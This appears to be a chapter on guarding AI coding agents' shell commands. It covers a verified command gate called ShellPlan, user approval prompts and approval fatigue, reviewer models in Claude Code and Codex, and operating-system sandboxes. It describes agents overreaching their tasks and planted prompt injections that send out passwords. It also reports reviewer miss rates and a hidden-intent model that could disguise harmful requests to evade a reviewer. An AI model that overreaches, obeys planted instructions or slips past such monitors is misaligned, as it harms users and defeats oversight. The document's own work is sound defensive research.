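Some arguments have no fixed value when ShellPlan approves the plan. In `sort *.txt`, the wildcard stands for whatever matching files are in the directory when the command runs, and one of them may have a name that looks like an option. ShellPlan therefore expands such arguments itself just before it starts the program and checks them against the specification again. If they no longer fit, it stops.

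Stopping at this stage can leave a line half finished. In the plan `A && B`, A may already have run when B's expanded arguments fail the check. Li's design aims to stop cleanly and give a reason, with the output so far matching what Bash would have printed up to that point.

Redirections need the same treatment, because a path that leads into the workspace during the check may lead elsewhere a moment later. A read-only policy lets commands redirect output only to the null device. If the policy also allows writing in the workspace, ShellPlan opens the path one directory at a time, refuses symbolic links, and compares each directory's device and inode numbers with those it recorded earlier. It empties the file only after confirming that it is a regular file with no other hard links.

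To test this, Li had another process repeatedly replace a directory with a link to a place outside the workspace while ShellPlan tried to write to it. None of 1,000 attempts wrote outside the workspace, but 741 ended in an unhandled error because the directory had vanished in the middle of a check. Those failures were safe, but a user would see a crash instead of an explanation.

### Listing what a program may do

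ShellPlan has specifications for 20 utilities, including common inspection tools such as `grep`, `sort`, `uniq` and `sed`, as well as `find` and six Git subcommands that display information. Each specification lists the permitted options and number of arguments, and ShellPlan escalates anything else. By contrast, the entry for `find` in *safecmd* lists options to refuse and permits the rest.

The specification of `sort` leaves out the options that name an output file or a compression program. `uniq` may take at most one file name, because it would write to a second one. For `sed`, which edits text according to a small script, ShellPlan turns on its restricted mode, in which scripts can't run commands or read and write other files. ShellPlan first tries the script on empty input to see whether `sed` accepts it in that mode.

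These specifications let ShellPlan reject harmful commands that a parser alone cannot identify. Li assembled 55 harmful commands that use only permitted inspection tools, but in ways that write files or start programs. An early version of ShellPlan, which compiled commands the same way but had no specifications, allowed 32 of them. The finished version allows none. The eight vendors' checkers allowed between 9 and 47, and one allowed 20 despite having handwritten checks on the arguments of 15 programs.

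Git needs more than a list of options because its settings can name other programs for it to start. Before each Git command, ShellPlan reads the settings of the repository and any repositories nested inside it, and continues only if every setting is on an allowlist. The fifth condition above is needed because a program running alongside Git could otherwise change the settings after ShellPlan had read them.

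Of the other commands in the six-command session, `git push` is not a permitted subcommand. The policy used in most of the tests doesn't permit `rm` because it is not an inspection tool. A user can permit `pytest` or `npm` in a broader policy, but ShellPlan then marks `pytest` as outside its specifications and guarantees nothing about the effects of either program.

### Why `cd src` goes to a reviewer

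Consider another harmless search, which looks for function definitions in the `src` directory:

```
cd src && grep -rn 'def' .
```

ShellPlan escalates this line and gives "unsupported builtin" as the reason. A builtin is a command that the shell carries out itself instead of starting a program. `cd` has to be a builtin because every process has its own working directory. A separate `cd` program would change its own directory and exit, and the shell would start the next program in the old directory.

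ShellPlan has no shell to carry out `cd`, and its compiler doesn't track directory changes within a line. If it skipped `cd`, the dot in the second command would mean the whole workspace, and `grep` would search far more than the agent asked for. In a line that writes a file, skipping `cd` would put the file in a different directory from the one ShellPlan checked.

The agent can often get the same result without `cd`. For example, `grep -rn 'def' src` searches the same files, and ShellPlan can run it without asking. Li suggests having the compiler keep track of the working directory. This should not be difficult for a fixed path, but the compiler would also have to allow for links and for `cd` failing, as in the proofs in the previous section.

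### The two theorems

Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan. Write Π ⊢ P ok for "the policy Π authorizes the plan P", which means that every command in P meets the five conditions. The first theorem says that only an authorized plan runs:

> If Compile(s) = Escalate(r), or if Π ⊢ P ok does not hold, ShellPlan does not start any command in s or open any of its redirection targets. If Π ⊢ P ok holds, no part of s reaches a shell, and every process that ShellPlan itself starts is either a command in P that has passed all the run-time checks or one of a fixed set of read-only probes.

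The probes are small queries that ShellPlan makes for its own purposes, such as reading Git's settings. The proof is by induction on the plan's height, which is how deeply its parts are nested. ShellPlan starts the agent's programs in only one place, after the run-time checks, so the claim is true of a single command. A nested command is a smaller plan than the one that contains it, so if the claim holds for all smaller plans, it holds for the larger one.

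This theorem needs no assumptions about what `grep` or `sort` do. It would remain true if `sort` erased the disk. The second theorem concerns effects, and it applies only if every command in P has a specification:

> Started(P) ⊆ Commands(P) ∪ Probes ∪ TrustedHelpers
>
> Written(P) ⊆ Redirections(P) ∪ SortTemporary ∪ GitIndex

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also in the collection on the right, and ∪ combines collections. Started(P) therefore contains only commands in the plan, ShellPlan's probes, and helper programs named in settings that the user trusts. Written(P) does not count anything the trusted helpers write. It contains only the targets of checked redirections, temporary files that `sort` creates for large inputs, and an index file that Git may refresh when it displays a repository's state.

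For `grep -rn TODO src | sort | uniq`, Commands(P) contains three commands and Redirections(P) is empty. The line uses neither Git nor settings that name a helper, so by the theorem it may write only `sort`'s temporary files.

This has the form a safety proof requires, because it covers every starting state that satisfies the assumptions. ShellPlan still allows some writes that a policy against all writes would forbid, such as refreshing an index, though few people would object to that.

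### A trusted host and well-behaved programs

The second theorem depends on two assumptions. One is that the attacker controls nothing outside the workspace, which is the trusted host assumption described earlier. An earlier command can make this assumption false. For example, if a user once approved a change to the Git settings in their home directory, ShellPlan would trust whatever the agent put there.

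The other assumption is that each of the 20 utilities behaves as specified. Given arguments that fit its specification, a utility must write no files beyond the two exceptions, start other programs only as trusted settings direct, and interpret its options as the specification defines them. Most of the theorem's content comes from this assumption. If it is false for one option of `sort`, the theorem does not cover lines that use that option. ShellPlan itself ensures that every program in the line has a specification and receives exactly the arguments that passed the check.

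Li tested parts of this assumption. If ShellPlan and a program differed on whether an option takes the next word as its value, they would interpret every later word differently. A scan of 1,213 options found no such mismatches in the final version; an earlier version had nine. Git started no unexpected programs in 765 monitored runs with the permitted settings.

The scan of options shows that ShellPlan interprets them the same way the programs do, but it doesn't show that every permitted option is free of side effects. It also applies only to particular versions, such as `grep` 3.11 and Git 2.43.0. A system like Caruca, which determines what a program does by running it thousands of times, could help with both limitations.

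Neither theorem covers reading secrets. The specifications limit a program's options and the number of its arguments, not which files it may read. ShellPlan does escalate `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, but only because it doesn't support the `~` abbreviation.

### Attacks on ShellPlan

Under policies that permit only reading, ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 cases in six sets of attack commands. A further 207 attacks, from exercises in which several language models tried to defeat it, also failed. These results are informative only alongside the number of harmless commands that ShellPlan allows.

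Li compared both kinds of error under a read-only policy, using a separate set of 161 commands that only read and 316 that do more than read.

| Checker | Needless prompts, of 161 | False allows, of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| ShellPlan | 12 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Codex | 37 (23.0%) | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 (17.4%) | 2 |
| Continue | 18 (11.2%) | 18 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 (3.7%) | 39 |
| OpenCode | 4 (2.5%) | 48 |

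ShellPlan did better than Codex, Mistral Vibe and Continue in both columns. Gemini CLI and OpenCode interrupted the user less often, but they allowed dozens of commands that the policy prohibits. ShellPlan took a median of 0.035 milliseconds to translate and check a command, too short a delay for users to notice.

### Ten models, four arrangements

To see what agents do after a refusal, which a list of commands can't show, Li ran ten language models on 19 tasks under each of four arrangements, for a total of 760 runs. Nine of the tasks contained hidden attacks and six were ordinary development work. The other four were harmless but called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, such as `~`.

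The four arrangements were no gate, a language model (DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash) that judged each command, the checker from the coding agent Roo Code, and ShellPlan. All three gates had the same policy, which allowed 15 inspection commands and denied `rm`, `curl` and `sudo`. No one was there to approve commands, so an escalated command failed, and the agent could try another command or read files with a separate tool.

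| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 60 | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed, of 40 | All harmless tasks, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

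ShellPlan stopped every attack and performed about as well as the other gates on ordinary tasks. It did worse on tasks with unsupported syntax, where it escalated the first attempt in all 40 runs and the agents completed only 25. Li chose those tasks to provoke escalations, so the total of 74 completed runs is probably lower than it would be for a typical mix of work. The lack of an approver also lowered the total, because a person could have allowed the harmless commands, though that would have meant an interruption in 54 of the 100 harmless runs.

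The judging model compares better with ShellPlan than the attack column suggests. With 90 attack runs per arrangement, the 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rate overlap: ShellPlan's extends up to 4.1%, and the judge's starts at 3.1%. The judge also allowed more of the harmless work. But it took about six seconds per task, and its verdicts carry no guarantee.

ShellPlan hinders weaker models much more than strong ones. With ShellPlan, the six strongest models completed all 36 of their ordinary tasks and 20 of their 24 tasks with unsupported syntax. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 33 with no gate. After an escalation, a capable model usually rewrites the command in a form that ShellPlan accepts, while a weaker one is more likely to give up or repeat itself.

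A larger experiment, with 25 tasks designed to get past gates, gave the same result on attacks. The agent attempted something harmful in 208 of 250 runs with ShellPlan, which stopped every attack. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 146 of 250 runs. Li ran ShellPlan and the other arrangements at different times and on different machines, so this comparison is slightly less controlled than the one in the table.

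### Replaying recorded sessions

Commands from tasks written for a benchmark may not resemble those that agents issue in practice, so Li also replayed 60 recorded agent sessions after setting the predictions and method. Of the 60 sessions, 48 came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which agents fix real problems in software projects, and 12 came from OpenHands, a platform for coding agents.

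Tracing the commands as they ran showed which steps were read-only. ShellPlan allowed 343 of the 456 read-only steps (75%) in the SWE-bench sessions, slightly more than the 73% Codex's checker allowed. It allowed none of the 108 read-only steps in the OpenHands sessions.

The result was zero because OpenHands began every command by moving to the project's directory with `cd`, which made ShellPlan escalate the command whatever the rest of the line contained. An agent that does this would ask for approval of every step, and its user would soon turn ShellPlan off or start approving without reading.

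Two commands, `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl`, account for 198 of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan escalated across both groups. `nl` was missing from the policy. If ShellPlan supported both, and nothing else in those lines caused an escalation, it would allow 541 of the 564 steps, or 96%. Nobody has tested this, and the code added to track directories could introduce mistakes.

The replay also tested the second theorem. Under the read-only policy, ShellPlan allowed 348 commands in the SWE-bench sessions. Five of them refreshed Git's index, an exception stated in the theorem, and none had any other prohibited effect. When a broader policy also permitted `pytest`, 44 of 398 allowed commands had effects beyond the theorem's exceptions. All 44 were `pytest` runs, which the theorem does not cover.

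ShellPlan is weaker on commands that change files. Under policies that permit changes in the workspace, it protected all eight Git metadata files in the test but allowed at most 4 of 20 ordinary changes. This matters less because agents usually have a separate tool for editing files. Still, for now ShellPlan mainly lets agents inspect files without asking for approval.

### Where ShellPlan and Bash still differ

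The theorems guarantee that ShellPlan runs the plan it checked, but not that the plan does what the same line would do in Bash. Li checks this agreement by testing. A proof would need a formal definition of Bash, and Smoosh defines only the POSIX shell language. In the SWE-bench sessions, ShellPlan's results matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. Of 1,523 other shell commands, ShellPlan accepted 434, and one of those gave the wrong output because a nested command inside a pipeline received empty input instead of the data from the previous program.

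That mistake caused no forbidden effect, but it could mislead an agent because the agent would see an empty result with no error message. Another fault affects how ShellPlan prints the name of the current directory in one rare case.

The remaining known fault is a security flaw that can arise when the policy permits writing in the workspace. A particular arrangement of links can keep ShellPlan from recognising a directory as Git metadata, and it then allows changes there. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only metadata that ShellPlan recognises. In a follow-up test of 52 commands, Bash ran planted hooks after 20 of them and ShellPlan after none.

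Earlier versions had more serious problems. Two rounds of line-by-line review found 33 separate faults, 14 of which affected security. A third round found only the fault with the links and one of the two differences in output. The theorems apply to a mathematical model of ShellPlan, and the program can still depart from that model.

Li tested the model more directly by setting up an unmodified copy of Codex to send all shell commands through ShellPlan. In 23 monitored runs, every process that started matched either a recorded command or one of ShellPlan's probes, as the first theorem requires. ShellPlan has no control over programs that the agent's own software starts without a request from the language model. It also leaves the operating system's sandbox unchanged, whereas in Codex, according to OpenAI, an allow rule lets the command run outside the sandbox.

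All of these results come from a preprint whose only author designed ShellPlan, chose most of the attacks and ran the tests. The replayed sessions are the most convincing part because Li set the predictions in advance, especially since one of them, that ShellPlan's output would never differ from Bash's, was false. Li plans to release the code and the full proofs after the affected vendors have had 90 days to make fixes. Until then, other researchers can't check whether the program follows the model or try their own attacks.

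## Approval by a person or by a second model

An escalated command normally goes to a reviewer, either the user or a second AI model. The reviewer can allow commands that no checker could prove safe, which lets the agent keep working, but the safety of those commands then depends on the reviewer's judgement. Li's comparison of ten models had no reviewer, so every escalated command failed.

### What the user sees and can answer

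When the gate can't clear a command such as `npm install`, the agent's software pauses and shows it to the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask only whether to allow the action and give no context. Claude Code adds a short description, but the agent writes it, so the description may be misleading if the agent has misunderstood its task.

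The user can usually allow the command once, allow that type of action for the rest of the session (as in OpenAI's Codex), save a lasting allow rule, or refuse. Refusing stops the command but doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. If Ana refuses `npm install` because she doesn't want a new package in her project, the agent may look for another way to get it. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that products distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

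### When Codex and Claude Code ask

Both products have settings that determine how often the user gets a prompt. These are the main ones:

| Setting | When the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|
| Codex, `untrusted` | before any command outside a set of known safe reads |
| Codex, `on-request` | when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Codex, `granular` | for the kinds of request the user has selected; Codex rejects the others |
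| Codex, `never` | never |
| Claude Code, Manual | before file changes and most commands |
| Claude Code, auto | mostly after the reviewer model has blocked several actions |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | never |

In Codex, `never` turns off approval prompts but not the sandbox, which has its own setting. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises against turning off both. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files there and using `on-request`. It recommends read-only access for other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo. The `approvals_reviewer` setting sends requests to the user by default, but can send them to a reviewer model instead.

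Claude Code now starts in Auto mode by default, but some uses still start in Manual mode. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 in November, these include sessions started with `claude -p` (which runs a single request without a conversation), programs built on Anthropic's software kit for agents, and installations configured for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

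### What a person can judge and what they can't

A checker compares a command's effects with a policy, but this doesn't show whether the user wants those effects. Suppose Ana asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent fixes it and proposes `git push`. A good checker may be able to establish that the code will go to her team's own repository, but only Ana knows that she wanted to read the change before her colleagues saw it.

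People seem to use this knowledge. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests.

People are much worse at predicting what a command will do. A user who sees an unfamiliar option would have to look it up in the manual, whereas ShellPlan compares it with a specification in a fraction of a millisecond. To predict what a script will do, the user would have to read all the code it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, actions ran with automatic approval, sometimes because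 the user had turned off all prompts.

A better prompt would have the software work out what the command will do, so that the user only has to decide whether they want that. For `rm -r "$BUILD/out"`, it could show the directory that `BUILD` leads to, the number of files in it and whether Git has copies of them. Jing's gate already works out the directory. With that information, Ana could decide whether she wants to lose those files.

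### How closely people say they read

An informative prompt helps only if the person reads it. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them.

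In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either, since 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues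 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The survey shows that many developers who know about the dangers still click through prompts. It can't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because the sample was not representative and the adjustment may have missed other differences between the two groups. The only encouraging finding was that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands without close review.

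### What a 93% approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is the most widely quoted evidence of approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users approve reflexively. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most of the requests may deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges.

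Suppose that a share d of all requests deserves refusal. The user refuses a share r of those and a share f of the rest. Then:

> approval rate = 1 − d × r − (1 − d) × f

Users who review requests with very different levels of care can have the same approval rate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and another 60 are harmless but unwanted, a perfectly attentive user refuses those 70 and approves 93%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 7% at random also approves 93%, but on average catches fewer than one of the ten dangerous requests.

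OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99% of the requests it receives. This rate is higher than either figure for people, and fatigue can't explain it.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything. But some of the difference must come from the requests themselves, because users have many reasons to want a different plan, including taste, and few to refuse a search or a test run.

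### Testing people with a dangerous command

Measuring how closely people pay attention to permission prompts requires knowing which requests they should refuse. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

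The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation for this decline, but it can't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Many of them must have either not read the prompt or not recognised the danger.

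These numbers may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers had no files of their own at risk. Anthropic, which ran the study, was also about to make auto mode its default. The study reports how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones each refused. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems would have to be severe to reverse the result.

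Some users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Many also have a rule that allows any command starting with an interpreter such as `python`, which permits almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had such a rule for `python`. One user's rule allowed Codex to start a second, unrestricted copy of itself.

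### What repeated warnings do to attention

Researchers studied this problem in other software long before coding agents existed. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI to measure brain activity while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. In a related study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same effect with images of ordinary software, though it was stronger for security warnings. They attribute the effect to how the brain works, not to laziness or carelessness.

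This also happens outside the laboratory. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. Participants heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Unlike these warnings, each approval prompt contains a new command, but the window around it looks the same every time. Changing the window's appearance might make a developer more likely to notice when a prompt is unusual, but it wouldn't help them work out what an unfamiliar script does.

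### Fifteen prompts or forty-six

A gate can also reduce fatigue by asking less often. In Li's test with read-only commands, ShellPlan escalated 7.45% of them and Codex's checker 22.98%. If an agent runs 200 such commands in a day, the user can expect:

> 200 × 0.0745 ≈ 15 prompts
>
> 200 × 0.2298 ≈ 46 prompts

All of these prompts are needless. If the agent also proposes one dangerous command that day, the user has to spot it among 16 prompts in the first case and 47 in the second. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after their fiftieth prompt. The user would see a fiftieth prompt after roughly 670 commands at the lower rate and about 220 at the higher rate.

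This calculation assumes that the agent's commands resemble Li's test set and that nothing else triggers a prompt. Under Codex's default settings, most read-only commands run in the sandbox without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing also reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84% in the company's own use.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action separately is showing signs of strain. It cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries.

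People may approve actions they should refuse, even when a system picks the right ones to ask about. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated day of an AI assistant's actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. In one arrangement, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and escalated the other 10, which included all 7 that went beyond the assigned task and only 3 that didn't. But across all 113 participants in the experiment, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

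Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than asking participants to approve every action or having a model screen the actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the prompt appeared.

Approving individual commands is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Reviewing the results can catch a bad edit, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting files that have no backup or sending a secret off the machine.

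### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model decides on most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Built-in tools that only read or search don't need its approval. Edits inside the project don't need it either, because version control can show what changed. Claude Code applies the user's narrow allow rules before the model's review, but ignores very broad ones, such as a rule for any `python` command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage skip review.

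The review has two stages. First the model gives a one-word verdict, choosing to block the action if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and may change its verdict. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

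The instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or weakening security settings, and a few exceptions. They also explain how the model should determine what the user has authorised. For instance, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction.

The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Claude Code withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the decision. It also withholds files, web pages and command output, where planted instructions usually appear. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The reviewing model receives the proposed upload without the file's justification for it, and nothing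 in the user's messages requests it.

Anthropic also tried varying what the reviewer could see. A reviewer that could read everything was worse at catching when the agent overstepped. Showing it only the agent's actions led it to miss the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

When output is withheld, the reviewer can't always check where the agent got the details of a command. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for better protection against planted instructions. A separate check scans incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent about them. Claude Code has since begun giving the reviewer some facts about the repository, such as whether it is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

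### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex's reviewer checks fewer actions because routine commands run in the sandbox. It reviews only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as running a command outside the sandbox or connecting to a blocked address. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who would otherwise have been interrupted 720 times.

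The reviewer is a second Codex agent with its own instructions. It can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions if its policy permits them, and high-risk actions only with sufficient authorisation from the user. It refuses any action it rates as a critical risk. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | most shell commands and web requests | requests to go beyond the sandbox |
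| What it reads | the user's messages and the agent's actions | also the agent's visible messages and the output of its actions |
| When refusals stop the agent | after 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over | after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |

The second row shows the most important difference. Codex's reviewer can check the list that `abc123` came from and can run read-only commands to learn more. But it also reads the text that may have misled the agent.

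Users who disagree with a refusal can approve the exact action for one retry. This approval is much like the one-use credential in Jing's design. According to OpenAI, the retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval but can refuse again.

### Published error rates

Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions that their reviewers allow:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous cases allowed |
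|---|---|
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Auto mode, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, the commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Auto-review, artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

These figures can't show which product is safer, because each company used its own cases and some are much easier than others. MonitoringBench counts a success if the reviewer would refuse any action in a session, so the reviewer may catch a session but still allow its most harmful step. The 0.7% covers only attacks that run outside code or send data out. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer allowed 9.8%, though they thought most of the additional misses weren't serious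 enough to block.

The 17% is probably the most informative number because it comes from agents' real actions. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Changes to the instructions haven't fixed this without causing worse problems elsewhere. This weakness is awkward because understanding what the user wants is the main reason to use a language model here instead of a fixed rule.

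### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions to see what auto mode would miss. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

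Trajectory Labs also covered the two reviewers in its injection tests, in which 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded with permission checks switched off. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models, but only 0.09% (about 2 in 2,160) had succeeded without it. The test therefore mostly measured the models' own resistance to injection and provides very little evidence about the reviewer.

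With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded, or about 42 in 720, compared with 137 without it. In OpenAI's own injection tests, the reviewer allowed fewer than 1%. Those tests used different attacks, and Auto-review evaluates only actions that require approval, so some of the 42 may never have reached it. OpenAI also released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

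Neither test was fully independent, because Anthropic commissioned one and worked with Apollo on the other. Li and Liu's team had no product of this kind to defend, but they tested other models, and their results were mixed. The judge in Li's 760 runs stopped most attacks, but in one experiment CARE let more harmful commands run with its model than without it.

### A reviewer that doesn't tire

The case for a reviewer model is strongest when it is compared with how people review commands in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode was as strict after 50 prompts as at the start. It can also read a long script in full and compare it with everything the user has asked for, which few people would do hundreds of times a day. Because it rarely interrupts, users also have less reason to turn off all permission checks.

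Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A model's approval is also a judgement rather than a proof. When ShellPlan allows a command, its theorems state which effects are possible under which assumptions. Neither a reviewer model nor a human reviewer provides such a statement, so once either can approve commands that a sound gate escalates, the gate no longer guarantees that every command that runs is safe. But a product's reviewer model makes similar mistakes for all of its users, and an attacker can install the same product and practise on it until an attack works.

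The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistake. If they failed independently, an attack that fooled the agent one time in five and the reviewer one time in a hundred would succeed one time in five hundred. But if the same text can fool both, an attack that gets past the agent is more likely to get past the reviewer, and the combined rate could be higher. Claude Code reduces this risk by hiding the text from its reviewer. The reviewer still reads the user's messages, though, so it will see any planted instructions in a web page that the user pastes into one.

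Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

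## Confining a command with an operating-system sandbox

A sandbox lets a command start, and the operating system blocks each forbidden operation when the command or any process it has started attempts it. A gate or a reviewer, by contrast, has to work out beforehand what the command will do. If `pytest` loads a test that launches a shell to delete Ana's photos, the kernel blocks the deletion just as it would block a plain `rm`.

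A sandbox avoids the problem that no checker can judge every command. The proof of that used the line `./P; rm ~/thesis.tex`, which is safe only if the program P never halts. In a sandbox that permits writing only in the workspace, nobody needs to know whether P halts. If it does, `rm` runs but can't delete the thesis, because the file is outside the workspace.

Let κ stand for the sandbox's settings, B(κ) for the effects they permit, and Eff(s, σ, κ) for the effects of running s from state σ inside the sandbox. If the sandbox works correctly, then:

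> Eff(s, σ, κ) ⊆ B(κ) for every command s and every state σ.

This statement covers all commands at once, whereas a proof that a command is safe covers every starting state but only that command. But the settings can only express limits that the operating system can apply to a single operation, such as "no writing outside this directory", and not rules like "delete only what Ana no longer needs". If B(κ) includes every change to the workspace, a command that erases the workspace satisfies the statement.

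A sandbox blocks actions while a command is running. If a build script deletes the old build and then tries to download a component, the old build will already be gone when the sandbox blocks the connection.

### Namespaces and bubblewrap

Linux offers several separate kernel features for restricting processes, and sandboxing tools combine them. One of these is the namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network. Claude Code and Codex both use a small program called bubblewrap to set up namespaces and start a command inside them. A simplified call for Ana's project might look like this:

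```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /home/ana/site /home/ana/site \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net --new-session \
      bash -c 'pytest'
```

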